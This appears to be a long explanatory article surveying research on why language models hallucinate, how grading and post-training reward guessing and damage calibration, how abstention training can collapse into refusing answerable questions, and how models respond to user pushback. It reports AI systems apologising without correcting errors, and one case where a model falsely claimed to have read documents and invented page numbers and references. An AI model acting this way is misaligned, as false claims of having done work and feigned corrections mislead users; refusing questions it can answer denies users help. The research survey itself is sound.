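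The exact theorem subtracts corrections from the 20%. Excluding δ, these total about one percentage point for birthdays with a billion training examples, but about 12 points with a million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved an earlier version that left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

A better method can prevent many confident errors, though it can't help a model work out a birthday it never saw in training. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and finds the correct answer, one.

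The inequality is also limited because it depends only on the probabilities a model gives to texts. A network could contain a usable signal that a person's birthday was not in its training data and still spread its probability over possible dates, because the texts it was trained on state dates.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer therefore earns 0.6 points on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score as long as the guess has some chance of being right. A model that guessed a thousand unknown birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance on each, would earn about three points more on average than one that said it didn't know.

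Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should take off points for errors and state the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

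The expected score for answering is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points, so the model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
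| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

AA-Omniscience, whose index deducts one point for each error, corresponds to the 50% row. But Kalai and colleagues don't think a few tests like this will change much while the main ones still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers strictly as right or wrong. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, since a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing.

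OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, but if each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer right ones, though the two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain.

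However, evaluations can encourage guessing only indirectly, by leading developers to choose training methods that raise scores. The scores themselves are not a training signal, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". No experiment has compared an industry with reformed leaderboards to one without them. Google's recent models decline to answer far more often than their predecessors. This could mean that a leaderboard that penalises wrong answers has begun to influence developers, or that developers can fix the problem before the main benchmarks change.

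Researchers have tested the narrower claim that right-or-wrong rewards in training remove abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two reward rules. The binary rule penalised wrong answers and abstentions equally, and abstention quickly fell to almost zero. The ternary rule gave a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the model continued to abstain on a meaningful share of questions. The results differ because of how each rule treats an abstention and a false answer to the same question. The binary rule gives them equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, while the ternary rule gives the abstention a higher reward.

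*KARL* (2026) found the same fall under a binary reward, while accuracy rose steadily. So right-or-wrong rewards have some benefit for developers, because they make the model try questions it might otherwise have declined, and it learns to answer some of them.

These experiments support the second part of the argument, about what such rewards do, but they don't show that grading is the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work in which the reward models used in RLHF tended to favour confident replies whether or not they were correct. If that is common, reforming benchmarks would still leave some incentive to guess.

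### What post-training does to calibration

If post-training rewards guessing, a chat model's probabilities should become a poorer guide to whether it is right. Suppose the evidence in the training text makes one answer 70% likely and another 30% likely. The pre-training penalty is lowest, on average, when the model gives the answers those same probabilities. If the reward in post-training depends only on whether the answer is right, a model that answers in those proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the first answer is right 70% of the time. Post-training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although the evidence for it has not changed.

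In the classic example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the post-trained model was much less so. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, notes that post-training made GPT-4 hallucinate less but also made it less calibrated. Both can happen at once because a model may be right more often and still be too sure of the answers it gets wrong.

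*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models from the Mistral-7B family to find which training stage harms calibration. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through DPO was badly miscalibrated. This is roughly what the calculation predicts, since imitation uses the same penalty as pre-training and DPO does not. In the Olmo models, by contrast, imitation caused most of the loss of output diversity. The Mistral comparison covers only one family of small models. It also found poor calibration on maths problems when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, even in base models.

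In the newest measurement, from June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each with its base model, on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They measured a model's confidence in an option as the probability it gave to that option's letter.

They summarised the results as expected calibration error. They sorted the options into ten bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by the number of options in it. For example, if 60 of 100 options are in a band with 95% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 40 are in a band with 55% average confidence and 50% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

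| Version, averaged over the six models | Accuracy | Calibration error | Range of calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Post-trained, prompted like a base model | 72% | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Post-trained, prompted as a chat | 73% | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.42 |

Post-training accounts for most of the damage, and the chat format adds a little. The damage varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 to 0.11, while the small Gemma model went from 0.06 to 0.42.

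Asking a chat model how sure it is does not help much. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for the percentage chance that it was correct. The chat versions had calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.71. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always answered "95%" would score 0.70.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the assistant's answer, depending on how they asked. They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence, which improved calibration. The test may overstate this benefit, because three quarters of the options were false and almost anything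 that lowered confidence would have helped. It is less clear whether the method works as well on answers the models chose themselves.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and picking a letter is a narrow task. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes the loss of calibration as the normal result of post-training. Its explanation is that developers improve what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

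### Indifference, bluffing or an ignored warning?

There are three rival accounts of these errors. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, an idea Phil Davis had considered and dropped. In their view, a chat model is meant to produce text that looks like a person's, whether or not it is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also hides that indifference. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft form, and that the word "hallucination" wrongly suggests it was trying to see the world and failed.

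If a model were wholly indifferent to the truth, its claims would be unrelated to what it represents as likely. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured this indifference with an index equal to one minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's internal belief and its explicit claims. A truthful speaker scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the liar's claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. They found that RLHF raised the index.

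That result supports a modest version of the thesis, in which indifference to truth comes in degrees and preference training can increase it. The strong version, in which models have no connection to truth at all, doesn't fit the way they abstain once training rewards it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that favoured expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. The model then abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It couldn't have picked out those questions so well without some internal information about what it was likely to get right.

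Scott Alexander accepts that there is such a trace and compares the model to a pupil. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school but never writing "John Smith" under a history question, though the name would occasionally have been right. Embarrassment stops most people from guessing like that, but nothing similar stops a language model, which has gone through trillions of rounds of prediction in which even wild guesses were sometimes rewarded. Alexander therefore thinks the puzzle is why models ever decline to answer, and he credits post-training for that.

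This description fits the birthday errors well, since a guess should change when someone asks again, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. It fits popular misconceptions less well, because a model's most frequent answer on TruthfulQA was often the misconception. Those errors look more like falsehoods learned from the training text.

Alexander's account of the training also needs correcting. Pre-training does penalise bad guesses, because any probability given to a wrong token is taken from the right one. It rewards spreading probability well across the possible tokens, and a single bold guess appears only when the software picks a token from them. The rewards that favour a bold guess over admitting ignorance come in post-training, as Kalai and colleagues say.

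Alexander also reports that features related to deception are active inside models while they make things up. He first wanted to call the errors lies, but friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to hide. The active features wouldn't settle whether the errors are lies, because researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, and one that responds to stories about deceit may also respond to other invented text.

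The third account is that models have a warning signal that something else overrides. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced one such mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that lead the model to say it can't answer were active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed them. The model therefore answered when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined when given an invented name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model claimed he was a chess player. Ordinary errors could arise in the same way when a name is common enough to activate those features but the model has no facts about the person.

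Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for something similar in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their questions included some with no known answer and some about passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared the scores of the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer or abstain.

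The difference also helped to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the answerable question had the larger difference 81% of the time on average. But the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers made an answer more likely, and components in later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough. Making the earlier group ten times stronger almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, while making the later group a thousand times stronger hardly reduced wrongful answers.

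The figures only partly support their claim that this is a failure of control and not of knowledge. A signal that ranks pairs correctly 81% of the time is fairly noisy, so some of the 27% must be cases where the model had little to go on. A small classifier that they trained on the activity of those components is better evidence. It decided correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default, so the components must hold information that the models don't use when they decide. However, the experiment concerns questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A question about an obscure person's birthday does have an answer, and it may be harder for a model to detect that it never learned that answer.

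None of these findings contradicts Kalai and colleagues, whose inequality concerns the probabilities of texts and does not rule out an internal signal that the model leaves unused. Rewards that score answers only as right or wrong do nothing to encourage a model to use such a signal. A model that looks indifferent from outside may have a signal that it does not use. The practical question is whether different rewards would lead models to use it.

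### Training models to abstain

Models can say they do not know instead of guessing, but they then give fewer useful answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the share of attempted questions that Qwen3-8B got right rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, which tests facts about both famous and obscure subjects, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell by less than 15% of its original value.

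*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that rewarding "I don't know" affects models very differently. With a reward of 0.3 for that answer on medical multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It abstained on 41% of the questions, which leaves about 49% right. Granite-3.3-2B, trained with the same reward, abstained on every question. On open-ended questions, the models said "I don't know" so rarely at the start of training that reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward.

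A fixed penalty also sets a single tolerance for risk, but a pharmacist and a pub quiz team want different ones. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold in the prompt and having the model adjust to it. An earlier attempt to train this failed because the model behaved the same way whatever threshold the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the arithmetic.

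Many current training methods have the model answer a question several times, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and four abstain. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong replies end up at −1 and abstentions at +1. With a 9-point penalty, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The division therefore removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one unless the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

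He and colleagues left out the division. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. They therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for high thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer ends up earning 0.1 and a wrong one losing 0.9. The expected score is then *c* − 0.9, so the model should still answer only when *c* is above 0.9.

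With this method, a single 4-billion-weight model learned to respond to the threshold. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt asked for 10% confidence and on about 49% when it asked for 90%. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Per hundred questions, the higher threshold reduced wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10, but it also reduced right answers from roughly 55 to 41.

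Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A neural network learns by small adjustments and may overshoot and refuse everything, whereas a perfectly rational test-taker would respond to penalties as Kalai and colleagues intend. In *KARL*, a fixed ternary reward had already produced an "abstention trap", in which abstention rose fast and accuracy fell.

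If a model answers a question with probability *s*, training adjusts that choice in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Suppose most training questions are too hard, so that answering everything loses points on average. The model learns to abstain, and because all questions share the same network, it starts to abstain on easy ones too. By then *s* is so small that the rewards for easy questions barely change it. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty for straying from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor, so it can't raise *s* either.

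Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model answered well, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-weight model collapsed just as fast, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

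The researchers built the training mix to meet the condition for collapse, and they required the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which is more rigid than an ordinary chat. They accept that *TruthRL* avoided collapse, probably because its questions were easier on average or came with helpful documents. The model trained by He and colleagues did not collapse either, possibly because many of its prompts stated low thresholds, at which even a doubtful answer is worth giving. But the condition is not unusual, since most models of 2025 lost more points than they gained on questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience.

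Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, *c*. The report scores 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an honest report scores best on average. With this rule alone, a model could give absurd answers, report 0% and get full marks, so they add a larger reward for being right. The product, rather than the model, then withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below the threshold the user needs.

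In the small model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions it would answer from 47% to about 80%. The larger model ended with 94% accuracy and answered nearly every question. But the confidence came from a separate readout of the network's internal activity, not from words the model wrote. Che and colleagues have not tested whether a chat model would learn to write an honest percentage in the same way.

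## What do models do when a user says they are wrong?

When a user objects to a model's answer, either the user or the model may be right. Judging the model's next reply therefore requires knowing whether the first answer was correct and whether the model kept or changed it.

| What the next reply does | First answer true | First answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the claim | The true answer stands | The error stands |
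| Changes to the true answer | Does not arise | The model corrects the error |
| Changes to a false answer | An error replaces the true answer | A new error replaces the old one |
| Withdraws the claim and offers no other | The user loses a true answer | The user loses a false answer but gains no true one |

A model can apologise in any of these cases, but the apology counts as one without correction only if the first answer was false and the reply leaves the error uncorrected or replaces it with another.

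### Apologies that leave the claim unchanged

Alnasser and colleagues tested 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 210 questions in seven subjects, including health, law and history. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered every question once, and the researchers then raised several kinds of objection to the answer, each in mild, medium and strong wording. An objection might say that the answer was false, lacked evidence or, for advice, could do harm. This produced 2,310 scenarios and, across the 14 models, 32,340 replies.

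The models validated the user in 85% of replies, by agreeing, praising the objection or apologising, and openly resisted in only 2%. But they kept the original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

About 33% of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, so about 19% of all replies apologised without changing the claim. Replies with an apology changed the claim 41% of the time, compared with 32% for replies without one. The user's tone had more influence on apologies, which appeared in 23% of replies to mild objections and 42% of replies to strong ones, without a matching rise in revised claims.

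In one example, a model correctly said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user said this didn't seem correct, the model replied that the user was right, gave 1989 again and apologised for the error. That reply counts towards the 59%, although there was no error to correct.

The labels record whether a claim changed, not whether it was true, so the 59% is not the rate of apology without correction. In a separate check by Alnasser and colleagues, two language models rated about 96% of the 980 first answers to the factual questions correct. Each answer received nine objections, so only 300 to 400 of the 8,820 factual replies followed an error. Apologies without correction can therefore make up less than 5% of the factual replies. If apologies that kept the claim were as common on factual questions as overall, at least three quarters of those on factual questions followed a correct answer.

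Nobody scored the explanations and advice, which led to nearly three quarters of the replies and often have no single right answer. The 59% therefore includes both errors that the models left uncorrected and correct answers that they politely defended, in unknown proportions.

### Differences between models

Some models are much more likely than others to drop their claim when they apologise. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped theirs more often than they kept it. Across all replies, with or without an apology, GPT-5.2 dropped its claim 0.8% of the time and an old 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so 40% of the time.

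Capability doesn't explain these differences. Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both in the study's group of leading models, but Grok kept its claims at least 25 percentage points more often than the average model and Haiku at least 24 points less often. A model's firmness also depends on the user's objection. When the user said that a claim was false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it 23 points more often than it usually did. GPT-5.2 kept its advice intact 25 points less often when the user said that the advice could do harm. It hardly ever dropped a claim, so it presumably mostly softened the advice.

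Models also referred the user to someone else in 28% of replies about advice, compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. Referrals were most common for health (57%) and law (49%), where there is an obvious professional to recommend. One model had suggested common painkillers for frequent migraines. When the user objected, it apologised and said it was not authorised to give medical advice. Another apologised and said that three or four migraines a week were a warning sign that needed a doctor. Both replies count as dropping the claim, but the second gave the user a better reason to see a doctor.

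Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, labelled all the replies. On a sample of 320, its labels for apologies agreed almost perfectly with a human expert's (Cohen's kappa 0.94), but its labels for what happened to the claim agreed less well (0.52). Two human experts agreed with each other about as well on the claim (0.54), because it is often unclear whether a model has restated a claim or softened it. Merging "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced" raised agreement to 0.67. The share of replies with an apology is therefore reliable, but the share of apologies that left the claim unchanged is a rougher estimate.

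### When the first answer is wrong

Measuring how often models fix real errors requires questions with checkable answers. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested five models on about 5,100 mathematical word problems, roughly half of which had no solution. One unsolvable problem was how many crayons Faye has if she puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered −96. The models solved 85% to 98% of the solvable problems but recognised only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones.

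The researchers then followed up every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", repeated that question with the model's answer in it, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", a number they chose because it was never the right answer. The table shows what four of the models did after giving a number for an unsolvable problem. Each range covers the three follow-ups. To correct the error, the model had to say that the problem had no definite answer.

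| Model | Kept the wrong answer | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 77% to 92% | roughly 5% to 10% |
| GPT-4o | 73% to 77% | roughly 5% to 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 44% to 51% | 45% to 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% to 48% | 13% to 46% |

Claude corrected its wrong answers least often when the user suggested 36. After that suggestion, it replaced 39% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones, and the fifth model, Mistral 7B, replaced 56%.

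A model that changes its answers readily isn't necessarily better at finding its errors. On the solvable problems, DeepSeek corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers but gave up 31% to 43% of its right ones. It had initially solved 95% of the problems, so for every 100 problems, one round of doubt from the user gained it about three right answers and lost it at least 29. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers and about 72% of its wrong ones. Claude kept 98% of its right answers and corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong ones, though it had only about 50 wrong answers. Both GPT-4o and Claude were more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, but they left most of their errors uncorrected.

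These follow-ups were mild. A user who asks "Are you sure?" hasn't said that the answer is wrong, and a model may reasonably treat the question as a request for confirmation. Lachenmaier and colleagues did not count apologies. Some of the models they tested were also already old, such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

### Answers that new evidence rules out

A model has a better reason to change its answer when it receives evidence against it. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to such evidence, using short videos. The user asks a question such as "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" and gives up to seven clues, one per message, such as that the object collides with something blue. The model replies after each clue and can see 24 frames of the video throughout. The clues are all true, and together they fit only one answer.

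In the conversations with seven clues, models named a candidate after the first clue 87% of the time, although several still fitted. When a new clue ruled out a model's previous answer, which had fitted all the earlier clues, the 14 open models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time, and the four leading proprietary models repeated it 15% to 29% of the time.

| Model | Repeated the refuted answer | Changed to an answer that fitted the clues | Did neither |
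|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| o3 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 62% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 54% | 32% |

Two rows total 101% because of rounding. The last column covers new answers that conflicted with a clue and replies with no usable answer. GPT-5.4 was the least likely to repeat itself, but nearly half the time it still failed to give an answer that fitted the clues. Its reasoning mode was off in this test, so it may do better in ordinary use.

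Models were also less likely to abandon a wrong answer the more times they had repeated it. On average, they abandoned it 62% of the time after giving it once, but only 24% of the time after giving it in four or more consecutive replies. Part of this decline may reflect question difficulty, since the hardest questions produce the longest runs of wrong answers.

A clue contradicts an answer only by implication, which a model may miss. In a separate test with 100 to 150 questions per model, the user said outright that the earlier answer was wrong and asked for a revision. One such correction, just before the last clue, raised InternVL3.5-8B's final accuracy from 29% to 40%. The other three models gained one to three percentage points, which could be chance.

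The room for improvement was limited because the questions were hard. GPT-4.1 was right 47% of the time when it received the clues over a conversation without corrections, and 55% of the time when it received them all in a single message. When the user corrected every wrong reply during the conversation, it was right 53% of the time, so persistent correction recovered most of the accuracy lost by spreading out the clues. But the user in this test always knew which replies were wrong, and a real user who knew that much would seldom need to ask the question.

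### Why feedback works better in other tests

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a much more favourable picture. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about a reply. They left out complaints that reflected only personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. They then asked a model to improve each reply, once with the user's feedback and once without it.

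The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when it was given the user's feedback, and in 70% when it was only told to improve its reply. For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, feedback raised the rate from 26% to 53%. The larger model could therefore fix most of the problems without knowing what the user had said, though feedback helped both models.

That instruction is probably one reason these figures look so much better than those for the word problems and videos. A request to improve a reply implies that something needs to change, while "Are you sure?" leaves that open. The feedback was also often more informative, since some users explained what was wrong or gave the right answer.

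Don-Yehiya and colleagues separated these kinds of feedback in a second experiment. They planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and maths. For example, they named the wrong software library or reversed a condition. The table shows how often the models corrected the errors.

| What the feedback told the model | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no feedback) | 86% | 49% |
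| That the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Of the kinds of feedback tested, telling a model only that its answer is wrong most resembles ordinary pushback, and it helped the least. A model is more likely to correct its answer if the user explains what is wrong, especially if the model is small.

These planted errors may be easier to repair than a model's own. Another model had inserted them into otherwise sound answers, so repairing them didn't require knowledge that whoever wrote the original answer lacked. But if a model gives the wrong birthday because it never learned the right one, telling it that it's wrong doesn't give it the correct date.

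The 89% is also less certain than it looks. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revised reply had dealt with the complaint. Its verdicts agreed well with a human's on the planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less on the real conversations (kappa 0.24). A revised reply might also seem to deal with a complaint but still be false, for example if the user says only that a date is wrong and the model replaces it with another wrong date. The real conversations are therefore good evidence that models respond to feedback, but weaker evidence that they correct their errors.

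### Where the apology comes from

If the example conversations used in post-training contain apologies and raters prefer replies that apologise, a chat model will learn to apologise, whether or not it has learned to find its mistakes.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, conversational models often reacted badly to criticism because they had learned from internet discussions, where people tend to defend themselves. When a user told one of them that there was no need to attack people for thinking differently, it replied, "I think you're a loser." In *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), Ung, Xu and Boureau, three researchers at Facebook, tried to teach such models to take feedback gracefully.

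The researchers started with conversations that ended in an offensive remark. Paid workers wrote a reply objecting to it, and other workers then answered the objection in "a polite and considerate way that acknowledges the feedback". After checks, this produced 7,881 dialogues. Phrases such as "thanks for letting me know" and "I will reflect on that" came up often. They trained two models on the dialogues, mixed with ordinary conversation.

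Before the training, none of the models tested apologised in more than 19% of its replies to such feedback. Afterwards, the two trained models apologised in about 90% of theirs. Raters judged which of two replies was more likely to lead to a civil conversation. They preferred the larger trained model's replies to those of its original version by 83% to 17%, but showed no clear preference between the trained model's replies and replies written by people.

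Ung and colleagues wanted users to keep giving feedback, which developers could use for later training. They said they were not trying to make the models less offensive. Their models therefore learned to say "I'll be more careful next time" without being trained to be more careful.

The apologies could also spread to conversations that didn't call for them. In one trial, a quirk in the training data let a model use irrelevant details to predict when an apology was due. In ordinary conversation, 25% of its replies then contained "sorry", and only 40% of those uses were appropriate.

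The experiment shows that training on a few thousand examples can make apologies almost automatic, and that people like the result. But it predates today's chat models and doesn't describe how they learned to apologise. The feedback concerned offensive remarks, for which a sincere apology may be all the other person wants, while a factual error still needs the right answer. The raters also judged civility rather than accuracy.

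Rewarding corrections may be harder because a rater has to notice them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at pairs of revised answers in which only one had removed the planted error. When the larger model had written both answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired one in 55% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the answer with the error or called a tie, and it seemed to be swayed by improvements in style. When the smaller model had written the answers, Gemini chose the repaired one 81% of the time, probably because the errors a small model fails to fix are easier for a strong one to see.

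An apology, by contrast, is obvious to readers. If raters reward apologies reliably but reward corrections only when they notice them, models will learn to apologise more reliably than they learn to correct errors. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the pairs contained revised answers, not replies to an angry user. In a direct test, raters would compare replies that differ only in whether they apologise and whether they correct the error.

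### What an apology commits the speaker to

When a person apologises for a factual mistake, listeners normally assume the speaker accepts that the statement was wrong, and expect them to correct it if possible and try not to repeat it. Someone who says "Sorry, my mistake" and then makes the same statement again has broken the commitment that the apology implied, and others will remember.

Linguists who study conversation call the practical side of this "repair", the process Lachenmaier and colleagues were testing. Its three components are the source of the trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and the solution. An apology is none of these. It may smooth the exchange, but the repair is complete only when someone corrects the error or clears up the misunderstanding.

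People don't always admit a mistake when they apologise. A receptionist who says "I'm sorry, but the museum is closed on Mondays" is just being polite, and many of the replies in which models apologised and kept a true claim are similar. The Berlin Wall reply is stranger because the model agreed that there had been an error and then repeated the supposedly mistaken date.

A chat model's apology justifies few of the expectations that an apology from a person does. It is weak evidence that the model has changed its claim, as the small difference between 32% and 41% shows. A promise to do better normally has no effect after the conversation ends. Only the corrected answer is useful to the user, who still has to check it.

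An apology is more misleading when the model also claims to have fixed the error. *Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* calls this pattern the "False-Correction Loop". An independent researcher posted the preprint on Zenodo on 20 November 2025, and a newer version has since followed. The preprint describes one long conversation with a commercial chat model, which it calls "Model Z". The model said it had read scientific documents when it had not, and it invented page numbers, sections and reference codes for them. It then repeatedly apologised, said it had now read the document, and immediately invented more details.

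Each turn of this loop counts in the table of outcomes as replacing one error with another. The false statement about having read the document makes this worse by giving the user a specific reason to trust the next answer. The preprint presents the loop as a new discovery, but the basic pattern dates back at least to the day of ChatGPT's release in 2022, when it apologised and then repeated a false claim about tequila.

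The preprint also goes well beyond its evidence when it attributes the loop to rewards that favour coherence and engagement over accuracy. Its only evidence is the model's replies, which can't show which rewards shaped the model. The loop could have a simpler cause. If the model had no access to the document's text, every new description was another guess, even after an apology. One conversation shows that the loop occurred with Model Z, but not how common it is or what caused it.

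## Why does a correction often leave the answer unchanged?

When a user tells a chat model that its answer is wrong, the model sometimes repeats the error because it doesn't have the right answer. But models also repeat errors they are able to fix. Most proposed explanations concern how the old answer, which stays in the context, can influence the new one.

### Copying from the context

Language models are good at continuing patterns. Components called induction heads find an earlier passage that matches the latest tokens and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps when a character's name recurs in a story, but the model can also copy a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation.

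Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in agents, which are models that act by writing commands for other software. When a command fails, the surrounding program usually adds the command and its error message to the context, then lets the model try again. The error message is similar to a user's objection in a chat. Gumaan compared the model's probability of writing the failed command before and after the attempt.

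The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That number is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm. They measure differences between natural logarithms in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a rise of two nats multiplies it by about 7.4. For a failed command *a*, the change is

$$\Delta = \ln P(a \mid \text{context with the failure}) - \ln P(a \mid \text{context before the attempt})$$

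Δ was positive on average for all six models in the study, and in at least 90% of each model's cases. It would be negative if error messages worked as intended. The average rise was 17.4 nats per command, or about 1.03 nats per token, so each token became about 2.8 times as probable. Over a whole command, the probability rose by a factor of about 35 million, which is possible only because it started so small.

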